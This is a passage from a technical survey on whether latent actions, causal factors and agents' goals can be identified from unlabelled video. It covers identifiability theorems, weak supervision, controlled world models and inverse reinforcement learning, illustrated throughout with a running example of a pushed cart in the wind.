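Schmidt and Jiang offered a hypothesis and experiments but no proof. Sébastien Lachapelle supplied a proof in 2025, in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, for a slightly different training objective. Let x be the present frame and a one of k possible actions, which the demonstrator picks with probability π(a|x). The next frame is x' = g(x,a), with no randomness. The inverse model gives each code z a probability q(z|x,x'), and the forward model predicts the next frame as ĝ(x,z). Training minimises the average, over all recorded pairs of frames, of

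E_q‖x' − ĝ(x,z)‖² + β H(q(·|x,x'))

The first term is LAPO's reconstruction loss. In the second, β is any positive number and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero when the inverse model puts all its probability on one code, and about 0.69 when it splits its probability evenly between two. Lachapelle also requires both models to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the frames cannot cause a sudden jump in their outputs. There must be at least k codes. A game where the player can stand still or move in four directions, each with or without a jump, has ten actions, so eight codes would be too few.

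Lachapelle wants the codes to have three properties:

- Determinism: a given action in a given state always produces the same code.
- Disentanglement: the code depends only on the action, and not on the state.
- Informativeness: different actions have different codes.

A small example shows why good prediction doesn't ensure disentanglement. A robot can move left or right, and the inverse model assigns codes as follows:

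| State | Robot moves left | Robot moves right |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | code 1 | code 2 |
| x₁ | code 2 | code 1 |

The forward model also takes in the state, so it can decode code 1 correctly in both places and predict every frame perfectly. The codes are deterministic and informative, but code 1 stands for a different action in each place. If all three properties hold, the latent policy is the demonstrator's policy with the actions renamed, and one labelled example of each action is in principle enough to translate it. But in the robot's case, two labelled examples from x₀ would produce a translation that is wrong at every step in x₁. Schmidt and Jiang suspected this problem when their decoder stopped improving with more labelled data.

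Lachapelle warned of two failures, copying the next frame into the code and ignoring the code altogether. Both are also perfect solutions if nothing rules them out. If the code is a copy of the next frame, a push from 3 metres on a windless day has the code "4 metres" and a push from 7 metres has the code "8 metres". The code for pushing then changes with the cart's position, which violates disentanglement. Restricting the codes to a finite list prevents this.

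The forward model can predict correctly without using the code when the demonstrator's policy is deterministic. If the operator always pushes on one stretch of track and always rests on another, some distance away, the forward model can learn g(x,π(x)), the result of what she always does at x, and the inverse model can output code 1 at every step. Pushing and resting then share a code, so informativeness fails.

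Four assumptions exclude such solutions:

- Continuity. For each action, a small change in the present frame makes only a small change in the next one.
- Distinct effects. In every state, different actions lead to different next frames. This fails at the end of the track, where a cart pushed against the buffers stays exactly where a resting operator would have left it.
- Connected support. The states in which the demonstrator takes a given action form a single connected region. This fails if the footage comes from two separate tracks and includes no intermediate scenes.
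- Overlapping support. For any two actions, there is at least one state that belongs to the regions of both.

Lachapelle proves that continuity and distinct effects give determinism, that adding connected support gives disentanglement, and that all four together give informativeness.

The proof starts from the fact that a model with the true dynamics and the true actions would bring both terms of the objective to zero, so any best solution must do the same. Zero entropy means that the inverse model gives code 1 a probability of either 0 or 1 for any push. As the operator pushes from points further along the track, the frames change continuously, so this probability must also change continuously. It cannot get from 1 to 0 without passing through ½, where the entropy is not zero, so pushing has the same code everywhere in the region. If the footage comes from two separate tracks, however, the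 probability can pass through ½ in the gap between them, where no recordings contribute to the objective.

Informativeness follows by contradiction. Suppose pushing and resting had the same code. In a state that belongs to both regions, the forward model would receive identical inputs for the two actions and make the same prediction. But the two next frames differ, so the reconstruction loss could not be zero.

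In the theorem, a region includes its boundary, so the overlap assumption is weaker than it looks. An operator who always pushes on the first half of the track and always rests on the second satisfies it, because the two regions meet at the midpoint. A forward model that ignored the code would have to predict a one-metre advance just before the midpoint and none just after, which a continuous function can't do. But a real neural network can approximate that jump very closely with a steep slope, so the guarantee helps little in practice here.

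Schur also relies on continuity, combined with a no-collision condition, to keep an action's label the same from state to state. Continuity is a reasonable assumption about the physical world, but it is less certain that trained networks satisfy it. LAPO's quantised inverse model selects a single code from the start, without passing through probabilities, and Lachapelle conjectures that such a model can switch codes abruptly. The theorem therefore helps explain why short lists of codes work well, but it does not cover LAPO or Genie as their developers trained them.

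Connected support is also doubtful for large collections of video. Genie's footage came from hundreds of games, and the recorded frames probably don't form a continuous path from each game to the next. Without such a path, the theorem allows a code to mean "left" in one game and "jump" in another, but Bruce and colleagues found that codes kept their meaning across games. Perhaps it is easier for a single network to reuse a code than to learn a new one for every game, but that would be a tendency of neural networks that no theorem here guarantees.

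### What the theorem finds on a gusty day

A much larger limitation is Lachapelle's assumption that the current frame and the action completely determine the next frame, x' = g(x,a). This excludes the gusts and the ducks, which can change the next frame in ways that the current frame and the action don't determine.

Suppose we put the gusts back, with the probabilities of model A, the hard-working operator in changeable weather. The cart can again move by −1, 0, 1 or 2 metres. A model with four codes can bring the objective to zero by giving each displacement its own code. Lachapelle's theorem guarantees this result if we count the displacement as the "action", since position and displacement together determine the next position. The theorem identifies whichever cause, out of a finite list, determines the next frame, and that cause is the agent's action only if nothing else changes the frame.

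Cutting the list to two codes, to match the two real actions, doesn't solve the problem. Reconstruction loss is then lowest when one code covers the cart moving forward and the other covers it staying put or rolling back. If we read these codes as "push" and "rest", they are right 75% of the time.

| How to label each step | Share of steps labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Two codes with the smallest reconstruction loss | 75% |
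| "Push" every time | 80% |
| "Push" unless the cart rolls back | 85% |

The last row is the best possible result from the positions, even knowing all the probabilities. The model with two codes does worse than someone who never looks at the film. Its objective is wrong for finding pushes, and better training wouldn't help, since no other pair of codes predicts the cart's position better. Moving backgrounds cause similar trouble in video, and Lee and colleagues prove for linear models that minimising reconstruction loss makes the code include such exogenous change.

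Some theorems allow randomness. *Hierarchical Action Learning for Weakly-Supervised Action Segmentation* (2026) models video in two layers, with latent action variables above latent visual variables, and treats chance as an extra, independent input at each step. If each action-level block influences at least two of the visual variables, and some technical conditions hold, the action variables are identifiable as a block, meaning the estimates contain information only about the true action variables. But the conditions describe a position in a hierarchy, which things other than agents can occupy. A slow wind that moved both the cart and the flags beside the track would seem to meet the conditions too.

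### Letting time do the work of labels

An older line of research uses time to rule out the rotations that defeat ordinary independent component analysis (ICA). Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, cut a recording into segments and train a classifier to tell which segment each data point came from. To do this well, the classifier has to learn what changes between segments. If the hidden sources are independent and their statistics differ enough between segments, the classifier's internal features contain a linear mixture of the sources, each distorted in a way similar to squaring. Ordinary ICA can then undo the mixing. For normally distributed sources whose variance changes over time, the squaring can also be removed.

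The operator's choice c and luck l show why changing statistics help. Suppose that both have variance 1 in the morning. The rotated factors u and v, which are proportional to c + l and l − c, are then independent, so the morning's film gives no reason to reject them. In the afternoon the wind picks up, and the variance of l rises to 4. The correlation between u and v becomes (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. Requiring the factors to be independent in both halves of the day therefore rules out u and v but not c and l. Neither half of the film alone would be enough to identify c and l.

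A related method, permutation-contrastive learning, works for sources whose statistics stay constant but whose values depend on their earlier values. It trains a classifier to tell real pairs of successive data points from pairs in which the earlier points have been shuffled. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, explain that this can separate even sources with identical distributions if their dependence over time is, loosely speaking, non-Gaussian enough. They also give a general theory that covers both methods, treating the segment number and the previous data point as examples of an auxiliary variable. Any recorded quantity can serve as this variable if the sources are independent given its value and it affects them strongly enough.

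These methods suit footage of agents because successive frames are related and conditions change over a day. However, *Robust contrastive learning and nonlinear ICA in the presence of outliers* (2019) notes that the classifiers may be sensitive to outliers, and proposes more robust versions. It is also unclear how well the theory transfers to latent actions. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* considers using the current state as the auxiliary variable and concludes that this would require substantially stronger assumptions than observations alone can support.

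Even if time-contrastive learning completely separated the operator's effort from the wind, it wouldn't show which series was which. The modeller might guess that the wind is the one that changes more slowly, or that only the operator takes breaks. These guesses may well be right, but they rely on knowledge of winds and operators that isn't in the film.

### Few arrows from causes to effects

Hidden variables can also influence one another over time, and then time dependence may not be enough to separate them. Suppose a spring joins two carts, and each cart's next displacement from its resting point is 0.5 times its own present displacement plus 0.3 times the other's, plus independent bell-curve noise of equal size. The next sum of the two displacements is then 0.8 times the present sum, plus noise, and the next difference is 0.2 times the present difference, plus noise. A film of the carts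 therefore fits two descriptions equally well, one with two carts that affect each other and one with two independent quantities.

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, proposed settling such cases by choosing the model with the fewest arrows from causes to effects. Their example has a tree, a ball and a remote-controlled robot. The learner has the images and the commands sent to the robot, but not the objects' positions. A command affects only the robot. The robot can knock the ball, and the tree can stop the robot or make the ball bounce, but nothing moves the tree. If a model replaces the positions of the robot and the tree with their sum and difference, each command changes two variables instead of one, so the model needs an extra arrow. Under suitable conditions, every model that mixes up the variables needs extra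 arrows, so penalizing arrows leaves only models that keep the variables apart.

Those conditions are demanding, because commands and past positions must affect the hidden variables in sufficiently varied ways, and the pattern of arrows must distinguish the variables. The longer account, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024), drops the second requirement and works out which variables may stay mixed for any given pattern. It still assumes that hidden variables do not influence each other within a single time step. The paper justifies this by arguing that causes take time to act, so a high enough frame rate will separate cause from effect, but it acknowledges that slow sampling can break the assumption.

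A sparsity penalty also assumes that the right variables give the simplest description. For the carts on a spring, describing the system by its carts takes four arrows, while describing it by sums and differences takes two, so a penalty on arrows would favour the wrong description. Recorded pushes on one of the carts would count in favour of the cart description, because each push acts on one cart but changes both the sum and the difference.

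Most applications to agents use recorded actions. In the 2024 paper, some theorems require an observed auxiliary variable, such as the robot's commands, while others use only sparse dependence over time. When the commands are recorded, the agent's actions are known, and sparsity separates the parts of the world that respond to them from the parts that don't, but this doesn't recover actions that nobody recorded.

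*World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines mechanism sparsity with Lachapelle's theorem about codes. The method looks for a small part of the state that the action affects and the rest of the scene does not, such as the seven joints of a robot arm. The theorem then only has to hold for that part, so a warehouse full of unfamiliar objects need not matter. On nine simulated tasks, the system learned a world model about twice as efficiently as existing methods. But the proof assumes deterministic transitions, and the system starts from a small set of recorded actions. Liu and colleagues also explain that the approach can break down when different commands to a soft gripper produce nearly the same movement, or when an arm presses on a deformable object, because the forces on the arm then depend on the object as well as the command. The second problem is severe for the gusty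 cart, since the wind acts directly on the cart that the operator is pushing.

### What the agent responds to

Researchers can also apply sparsity to the policy, by asking which parts of a scene influence the agent's choices. *CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies world action models, which use one set of latent variables both to predict the scene and to choose a robot's actions. When a robot stacks one block on another, its movements depend on the blocks and the gripper, but a prediction of the next image must also include the tablecloth. Cheng, Tang and colleagues want to separate the variables that drive the actions from those used only for prediction.

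The data include every action, but the impossibility results still apply because two models can fit the images and actions equally well while their latent variables mix blocks and tablecloth in different ways. Cheng and colleagues prove, under certain conditions on how the action varies with the state, that without a sparsity constraint a well-fitting model's actions depend on at least as many latent variables as the demonstrator's, and possibly on more. If the model may use no more connections than the demonstrator did, the two patterns of connections must match, up to a renaming of the variables. The variables that the model uses for action then contain all the information in the ones the demonstrator used, and none from the others. This holds even if the tablecloth's position is correlated with the blocks', and it requires no dependence over time.

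They checked the theory on simulated data with 20 latent variables, four of which drove the actions. The four variables that their sparse model selected predicted the true four with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is perfect. But the four most heavily used variables from a model trained without the penalty scored 0.988, a difference within the variation between runs. Four variables picked at random scored 0.55. The sparse model's four variables also contained almost no information about the other 16 beyond what the true four contain, as the theory predicts.

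The robot experiments used Cosmos 3, a large world model from NVIDIA. Adding a sparse path from the image to the part of the model that produces actions nearly doubled the average success rate on 17 simulated household tasks. On the four tasks where the system did best, it succeeded 71% of the time with the whole image, 60% with only the patches the sparse path selected, and 25% with the same number of random patches. The selected patches clearly matter, but the full system also keeps its ordinary path from image to action. It therefore does not satisfy the theorem's constraint, and its higher success rate does not show that the robot acts only on the true causes.

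The theorem identifies the relevant variables as a group but does not separate them from one another, which Cheng and colleagues name as its main limitation. The group also mixes variables the agent can control with variables it cannot. If a walker stops to look at ducks, the ducks are among the variables that drive the walker's actions, although nothing the walker does affects them. Discovering this depends on a recording of the walker's steps. A method given only a film, with the actions hidden, would need some other way to distinguish the walker's pauses from everything else that changes in the park.

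## The view that a little outside information is needed and enough

A record of a walker's steps would show which pauses were the walker's own, but recording every step of every film takes a lot of work. Some researchers think that footage alone is not enough once the world moves by itself, but that footage with a small amount of outside information is. This information may be a few recorded actions, the name of whoever was acting, or the knowledge that two clips have something in common.

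### A few recorded actions

Alexander Nikulin and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment behind this view, in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*. They used four simulated tasks from the Distracting Control Suite: a running cheetah, a running walker, a one-legged hopper and a walking humanoid. For each task they collected 5,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps from a trained expert, then rendered them with videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and a body that changed colour. The experts had learned from the state of the body and never saw the distractors, so their actions could not depend on the background. This makes the test easier than footage of someone who reacts to things in the background.

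LAPO still failed. It did worse than a policy trained on the few labelled trajectories alone, without any of the unlabelled video. Nikulin and colleagues then built a modified version called LAOM. Besides dropping LAPO's codebook, they made four changes:

- The inverse model compares frames up to ten steps apart, which doubled the quality of the codes.
- Each code has 8,192 numbers instead of 128, which improved quality by another factor of 2.5.
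- The forward model predicts a compressed representation of the next frame, so the code no longer has to account for every pixel.
- Random shifts, rotations and changes of perspective during training keep the model stable.

They measured quality with a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts the true action from the code. Together the changes improved it eightfold, almost to the level reached without distractors. But a linear probe shows only whether the code contains the action, and a code of 8,192 numbers can also encode the background. A policy trained to imitate the codes has to imitate that background information too. LAOM's task scores were at most twice LAPO's and only slightly better than those of the policy trained on labels alone.

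Labels made a much larger difference. Nikulin and colleagues used labels not only at the end, to translate codes into real commands, but also earlier, by adding a term to LAOM's training that rewards codes from which a linear map can predict the true action. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, this multiplied the average score by about 4.2, to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is the score of a policy trained on every true action. The labels also made smaller codes workable. Cutting the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 lowered the score by 16% with labels and 63% without.

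In the gusty cart example, labels can help more when they are used to learn the codes than when they are added afterwards. Without labels, the best two codes for prediction were "moved forward" and "stayed or rolled back", and labels added later can only match each code to an action. More than half of the "stayed or rolled back" steps include a push, so the best match for both codes is "push", which is right 80% of the time. Labels used during learning can instead lead to codes that separate rolling back from everything else, which reaches the maximum accuracy of 85%.

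A few labels would also settle whether the operator is hard-working or the wind is helping. In a hundred recorded steps, model A predicts about 80 pushes and model B about 50, and chance would rarely shift either count by more than ten. But the sample has to be typical. Labels from a force sensor fitted only on calm days would not show how she behaves on windy ones.

The labelled 2.5% of the data is still about 128,000 steps for each task, so the outside information is "little" only relative to the whole dataset. The labels also had to come from the same kind of footage. When Nikulin and colleagues trained the codes on three of the bodies and used labels from the fourth, labels during training helped, but the final policy was no better than one trained from scratch on the labels alone. This suggests that combining internet video with labels from a robot may not work well.

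Even the runs without labels were not strictly unsupervised. Nikulin and colleagues chose the settings for LAPO and LAOM by the linear probe's error, which requires the true actions to compute. They disclose this and describe the results as an upper bound on what each method can do. LAPO failed even with this help, which an ordinary user would lack, so its failure is more convincing. LAOM's eightfold gain is less convincing because they measured it by the same probe error they had used for tuning.

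Removing LAPO's codebook greatly improved the codes on footage without distractors, but made almost no difference with distractors. This looks at odds with Lachapelle's theorem, which supports using a short list of codes. But the theorem assumes a finite list of actions that, together with the present frame, fully determine the next one. The simulated bodies have continuous controls, so their actions don't form a finite list even on clean footage. When the background moves, the action and present frame no longer determine the next frame, and a small code may then hold the background instead of the action. Nikulin and colleagues also saw no sign of the copying that a codebook is meant to prevent. They suggest that codebook collapse, to which LAPO's kind is prone, may also be a cause, though a newer type that avoids it did little better.

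Other work also finds that a small number of labels helps a lot. *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (2025) reports strong performance with about a tenth of the action labels that methods trained only on labelled data need. *LAFP* puts the useful amount at around 10% of the data, and lists substitutes for labels that other researchers have tried, including optical flow, the robot's own state readings and a skeleton of the robot. It is less certain that labels are *needed*. *Segment to Focus* (2026) points out that using labels brings back the dependence on them that latent action models were designed to remove, and looks for a way to restore the codes without them. The experiment by Nikulin and colleagues shows that two methods needed labels, but another method might not.

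### Knowing who acted

It is too late to record the actions in video already on the internet, but the name of the person acting is often attached. Schur proves that this can be enough. In the television example, the set is probably changing the channel itself if the channel changes equally often whoever is watching, but if it changes more often for some viewers than for others, the viewers must be causing some of the changes.

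That inference depends on two assumptions. The dynamics must be the same for everyone, and a viewer's identity must affect the next picture only through the button. Schur calls the second an exclusion restriction. It fails if the restless viewer owns a worse television. For the cart, it fails if one operator is stronger, so that the same push moves the cart further, or if one operator always works on windy days, in which case the method would attribute the wind's effect to the operator.

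In the equation P = TΠ, the observed probabilities P and the habits Π now have a column for each viewer, while the effects T stay the same. Any alternative account of the television therefore has to fit all the viewers at once.

Suppose the picture flips at 20% of steps for a patient viewer and at 80% for a restless one. A broken set that ignores the button is ruled out, but many other accounts remain:

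| Flips if pressed | Flips if not pressed | Patient viewer presses | Restless viewer presses | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 10% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0.64 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 0.36 |

Schur chooses between them by minimising det(TᵀT), the squared volume spanned by the columns of T. For the television this is (p − q)², where p and q are the chances of a flip with and without a press. Minimising it attributes to the button only as much influence as is needed to explain the differences between viewers. The last row has the smallest value that fits, so the method returns flip rates of 0.8 and 0.2. If the television works properly and the true rates are 1 and 0, the method is wrong about the television and both viewers.

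The theorem excludes this case by requiring the viewers' habits to be "sufficiently scattered". Write each viewer's habits as a list of probabilities, one for each of k actions. The main part of the definition concerns the set of lists x that satisfy

x₁ + … + x_k ≥ √(k − 1) × √(x₁² + … + x_k²)

Every x in this set must be a sum of the viewers' lists, each multiplied by a number that is zero or more. With two actions, squaring both sides leaves 2x₁x₂ ≥ 0, so the set contains every pair of non-negative numbers. This includes (1, 0), which means always pressing and never resting. If every viewer rests some of the time, no such sum can equal (1, 0), because the resting can't cancel out. So one viewer must always press and, by the same reasoning for (0, 1), another must never press. The second part of the definition then holds automatically. Viewers who press 20% and 80% of the time don't meet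 the definition, however long the films are.

With more than two actions, nobody has to take the same action every time. Six people choosing among three actions are enough if each person never takes one action, takes another three-quarters of the time and takes the third a quarter of the time, and no two people share the same arrangement. But the condition still requires, for every action in every state, at least one person who never takes that action there. Schur's proof treats each state separately, so if the condition fails in some states, the result can still hold in the others.

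The films cannot confirm that the condition holds, because a reliable set with two moderate viewers would produce the same flips as an unreliable set with two extreme ones. Even without the condition, the films show that the set flips at least 80% of the time when the button is pressed and at most 20% of the time when it isn't, so pressing raises the chance of a flip by at least 60 percentage points. One viewer's film could not establish any minimum for this increase. A recording of the set in an empty room would help more than a film of a third moderate viewer, because it would give q directly.

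Even a correct solution doesn't show which action is which. "Pressing causes flips" and "pressing holds the channel steady" are the same solution with the labels exchanged. Continuity keeps the labels the same across any connected set of states, so a few recorded actions can determine them there. No states connect the television's two channels, so it needs recorded actions for each. *Action-Free Offline RL via Demonstrator Diversity*, which gives the same theory in brief, suggests determining the labels through limited interaction with the environment.

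The theorem also assumes a known number of actions and exact probabilities. Schur proposes a way to train neural networks on the same principle, with one penalty on volume and another to keep the learned habits from becoming too similar. It reports no experiments with this method.

### Comparing two agents

*Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) introduced CRAFT, an earlier method that can work with much smaller differences between agents but makes a stricter assumption about the world. CRAFT takes two sets of videos with no record of the agents' actions, one from each of two agents in the same environment, and learns to recognise the part of the scene that the agents control. It doesn't recover the actions themselves.

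The idea is that agents with different habits move differently, while the ducks behave the same for both. Suppose that at a fork in the park, agent A turns left half the time and agent B three-quarters of the time. Given equal numbers of films, the odds that a left turn came from A are 2 to 3, and for a right turn they are 2 to 1. A duck taking off doesn't change the odds either way. CRAFT uses these odds in three steps:

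1. For each time step, it trains a model to estimate the odds that a pair of successive frames came from A.
2. Every film begins in the same controllable state, so the pairs from the first step fall into clusters, one for each state the agent can reach next.
3. It sorts the films by cluster and repeats the process for the following step, merging clusters whose frames a classifier can't tell apart.

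Levine and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed grows only moderately with the length of the films and does not depend directly on how complicated the background is. They credit Misra and colleagues with the result that no method can learn this in general without the second agent. They add that this is true even when the controllable part of the world is deterministic.

One test of CRAFT used an artificial problem with 30 time steps and 128 binary signals, only one of which was the agent's true state. Agent A acted at random, and agent B left the state unchanged three-quarters of the time. CRAFT found the state with 86.4% accuracy from 500 films of each agent, 97.7% from 1,000, and more than 99.9% from 5,000. A simpler method, which picked the signals that best revealed the agent's identity in a pair of frames, fell from 87.4% to 82.1% as the data grew. The decline came from a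 decoy signal that matched the true state in half of the films and was its exact opposite in the rest. The decoy changed whenever the state changed, so it identified the agent about as well, but it did not reveal the state. CRAFT avoided the decoy because it keeps track of where each film started.

The proof requires the two agents to differ in every controllable state, to ignore the background, and to act in a world where the same action always has the same effect. The last requirement rules out gusts that move the cart and a television that responds unreliably. Levine and colleagues also note that ignoring the background may not be desirable. If experts respond to something they cannot control, it may matter for the task, and a useful representation should include it. A more practical danger is that the two agents may have been filmed in different seasons. The ducks would then help identify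 the agent, and CRAFT could mistake them for something the agent controls.

### Pairs that share something

Recordings don't need labels for who was acting if they come in suitable pairs. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) studied pairs of images that share some underlying factors and differ in the rest, without labels for which factors changed.

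The operator's choice c and luck l show how this helps. If the operator makes the same effort on a still day and on a day with a tailwind, only l changes between them, but the rotated factors u and v both change because each mixes effort and wind. A modeller who knows that exactly one factor changes in each pair can therefore rule out u and v, which would be impossible with films of unpaired days.

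Locatello and colleagues prove the general case for independent, continuous factors that can be fully determined from the image. The modeller has to know how many factors change, and that number must be the same for every pair. The pairs must also vary enough to isolate each factor, so the method fails if effort and wind always change together. The method recovers each factor separately, up to rescaling and renaming, but still doesn't show which factor is the operator.

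Their practical method, Ada-GVAE, doesn't need to know how many variables the two images share. It encodes both images and measures how far apart the two encodings are on each latent variable. It treats a variable as shared if this distance is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest distances, and replaces that variable's two encodings with their average. The rest of the training is much like an ordinary VAE's.

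On five image datasets, models trained on such image pairs were clearly and consistently more disentangled than 9,000 models trained on single images. Reconstruction error also predicted disentanglement for pairs, though it had not for single images. Locatello and colleagues could therefore pick good models without labels, which largely solves the problem of choosing among random seeds. However, they constructed the pairs themselves, using the known factors of each image. Changes between successive frames of a real film are not controlled in this way, so the operator may start pushing just as the wind turns.

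Partial information can even be harmful. GVAE, an older method, requires information about which factors differ between the two images in a pair. When Locatello and colleagues specified only one changed factor in pairs where others had also changed, its results got worse, especially on images with many factors.

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what different kinds of outside information can guarantee. They split disentanglement into two properties, neither of which implies the other. A latent variable is *consistent* with the operator's effort if the effort stays the same whenever the variable does. It is *restricted* to her effort if changing that variable alone affects nothing but her effort.

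Labels for one factor may not be enough. Suppose the modeller knows the effort c for every day, and the model uses it as its first variable. The second variable could be luck, l, on days when c is positive and −l on days when c is negative. Luck is symmetric around zero, so this variable has the right distribution, and the model reproduces the films and the labels perfectly. The first variable is consistent with effort, but switching it from a hard-working day to a lazy one while holding the second variable fixed also reverses the wind.

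Pairs of recordings with the same wind, such as films of two carts on neighbouring tracks at the same moment, would expose the mistake. The model would generate some pairs in which the wind blows in opposite directions, which never happens in the real pairs. Shu and colleagues provide rules for combining such guarantees. For example, if every latent variable is consistent with its own factor, the whole representation is disentangled. They also consider comparisons, such as which of two days was windier. These may be easier to obtain than measurements. All of this assumes that the observation reveals every factor exactly, as a film with a flag in view might but a film of positions alone does not.

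### Knowing what somebody disturbed

Another kind of outside information is a list of the variables that someone disturbed at each step, such as the cart or the flag, without their new values. *CITRIS* (2022) is a method for learning hidden causes from video that comes with such a list. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) describes how to make one in an experiment by disturbing one randomly chosen factor, or none, at each step and recording the choice. In ordinary footage of an agent, a list of what the agent touched would already be a partial record of its actions.

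In return, CITRIS recovers the part of each variable that responds to disturbances, which *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, calls the minimal causal variable. For the cart, this would include its position but not its colour. CITRIS cannot separate variables that people always disturb together. It also assumes that causes take at least one time step to act, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that CITRIS fails to find the right causal structure when they act immediately, as when a switch turns on a light. An extension called iCITRIS handles immediate effects, provided that each disturbance completely overrides a variable's usual causes.

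BISCUIT, a 2023 method by Phillip Lippe and colleagues, replaces the list with a record of the agent's actions, such as a robot's motor commands, and learns which variables each action affects. It assumes that at every step the agent either interacts with a given variable or leaves it alone. BISCUIT still cannot separate variables that the agent always affects together.

### When every action is on record

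With a complete record of actions, it may seem that nothing is left to identify. But a model also has to learn what each action does, and the record may not show that. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, studied models that see images and actions, and have to learn both a hidden state and how actions change it. In their setting the state z follows

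z' = Az + Ba + noise

where a is the action, the matrix A describes what the world does by itself and B what the action adds. All quantities follow bell curves, and each image corresponds to exactly one state. An encoder turns images into states, and a predictor uses the encoded state and the action to predict the next encoded state. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best-scoring model recovers the state up to a rotation, along with the average effect of every action, if two conditions hold.

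The first condition limits how much the predictability of different parts of the state can vary. Each direction's score is the share of its next value's variance that the present state and action can predict, and the lowest score must be greater than the square of the highest. If the cart's position scores 0.8 and the wind 0.5, the condition fails. A curved function of the position, such as its square, can score up to 0.8² = 0.64, so an encoder might do better by storing the position twice, in different forms, and dropping the wind. If the position scores 0.7 instead, the limit is 0.49 and the wind's score meets the condition. In experiments, errors changed smoothly across this threshold, so models can do reasonably well even when the condition narrowly fails.

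The second condition is that the agent must sometimes act differently in the same state. Suppose the operator is trying to keep the cart at a mark. If she did nothing, the cart's distance z from the mark would shrink to 0.9z at each step, but she always pushes it a further 0.4z towards the mark, so the next distance is 0.5z. A model in which the distance shrinks to 0.7z without her and each push moves the cart half as far also predicts 0.5z, so it fits every recorded step equally well. But if she lets go 10 metres from the mark, the cart will be 9 metres away after one step, and this model predicts 7.

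Any random variation in her pushes would eventually be enough to tell her intent from the world's dynamics, but a model can still make large errors when the variation is small. If σ is the size of the random part of her actions, Zhang and colleagues show that a model with a small excess error δ on her usual behaviour can have an error of δ/σ² on actions that vary more widely. With σ = 0.1, that error is 100δ. They constructed this case, and training need not produce such a model. But their experiments, with four different mappings from states to observations, showed the same pattern. Without random variation, models predicted the recorded behaviour accurately but other actions badly. When there was enough variation, they predicted both accurately, and planning errors almost disappeared.

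Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only linear dynamics with bell-curve noise, and it doesn't determine the rotation of the state. Rotation is the same operation that turned choice and luck into u and v, so the model can correctly predict what a push will do while each of its coordinates mixes the cart with the wind.

Skilled demonstrators may therefore reveal little about what actions do, because they rarely depart from the best action. A second operator with different habits can supply the missing variation, even if neither operator acts at random. If the second operator pushes the cart back by only 0.2z, the true next distance is 0.7z, but the rival model predicts 0.6z.

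## The view that goals stay open even when every action is known

A complete record of the operator's pushes and a model that correctly predicts what a push will do in any wind are still not enough to determine her goal. If she always pushes towards the shed, she may want the cart in the shed, be paid by the metre, or be trying to reach the road but mistaken about its direction.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Its methods usually assume that the agent does what is best for its goal, apart from random mistakes. But people also make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a method that allows only for random mistakes may treat the results as what they wanted. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) found that an observer who assumes nothing about how well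 an agent pursues its goal can't rule out any goal from behaviour alone.

### A reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy:

π = p(R)

The planner covers everything about how well or badly the agent pursues its goals, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. To separate the problem from any shortage of data, the argument assumes the observer has perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment. The observer can therefore predict every action, so further observation would add nothing.

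For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy is enough to prove this.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose an assistant acts without knowing the reward. If the reward is R, the assistant's shortfall is the gap between the best possible result and its own. If the reward is −R, the worst result under R becomes the best, so the shortfall is the gap between the assistant's result and that worst one. The two shortfalls add up to the distance from best to worst, so at least one of them is half that distance or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues the general result that, whatever the assistant does, some reward that fits the agent's behaviour makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

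A world with two states shows what the alternatives look like. The cart is either outside the shed or inside it. On a calm day the operator always pushes when it is outside and always rests when it is inside. The obvious reading is that she wants the cart in the shed and knows how to get it there. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" readings, which can be built for any policy:

| Reading | Reward outside: push / rest | Reward inside: push / rest | How she chooses |
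|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Follows this routine whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Under the greedy reading, the agent gains a point for doing whatever she does. Under the anti-greedy reading, she loses a point for the same actions but seeks out losses, so both readings predict the same behavior.

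All three predict the same pushes but call for different help. An indifferent operator has no goal to help with, and a greedy one is already getting as much as she can. An anti-greedy operator is getting everything wrong, so a helpful assistant would hold the cart still outside the shed and push it back out if it got in. The obvious reading also has an opposite, in which she wants the cart kept out of the shed but always chooses the worst action for that purpose.

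### Why simplicity does not pick out the goal

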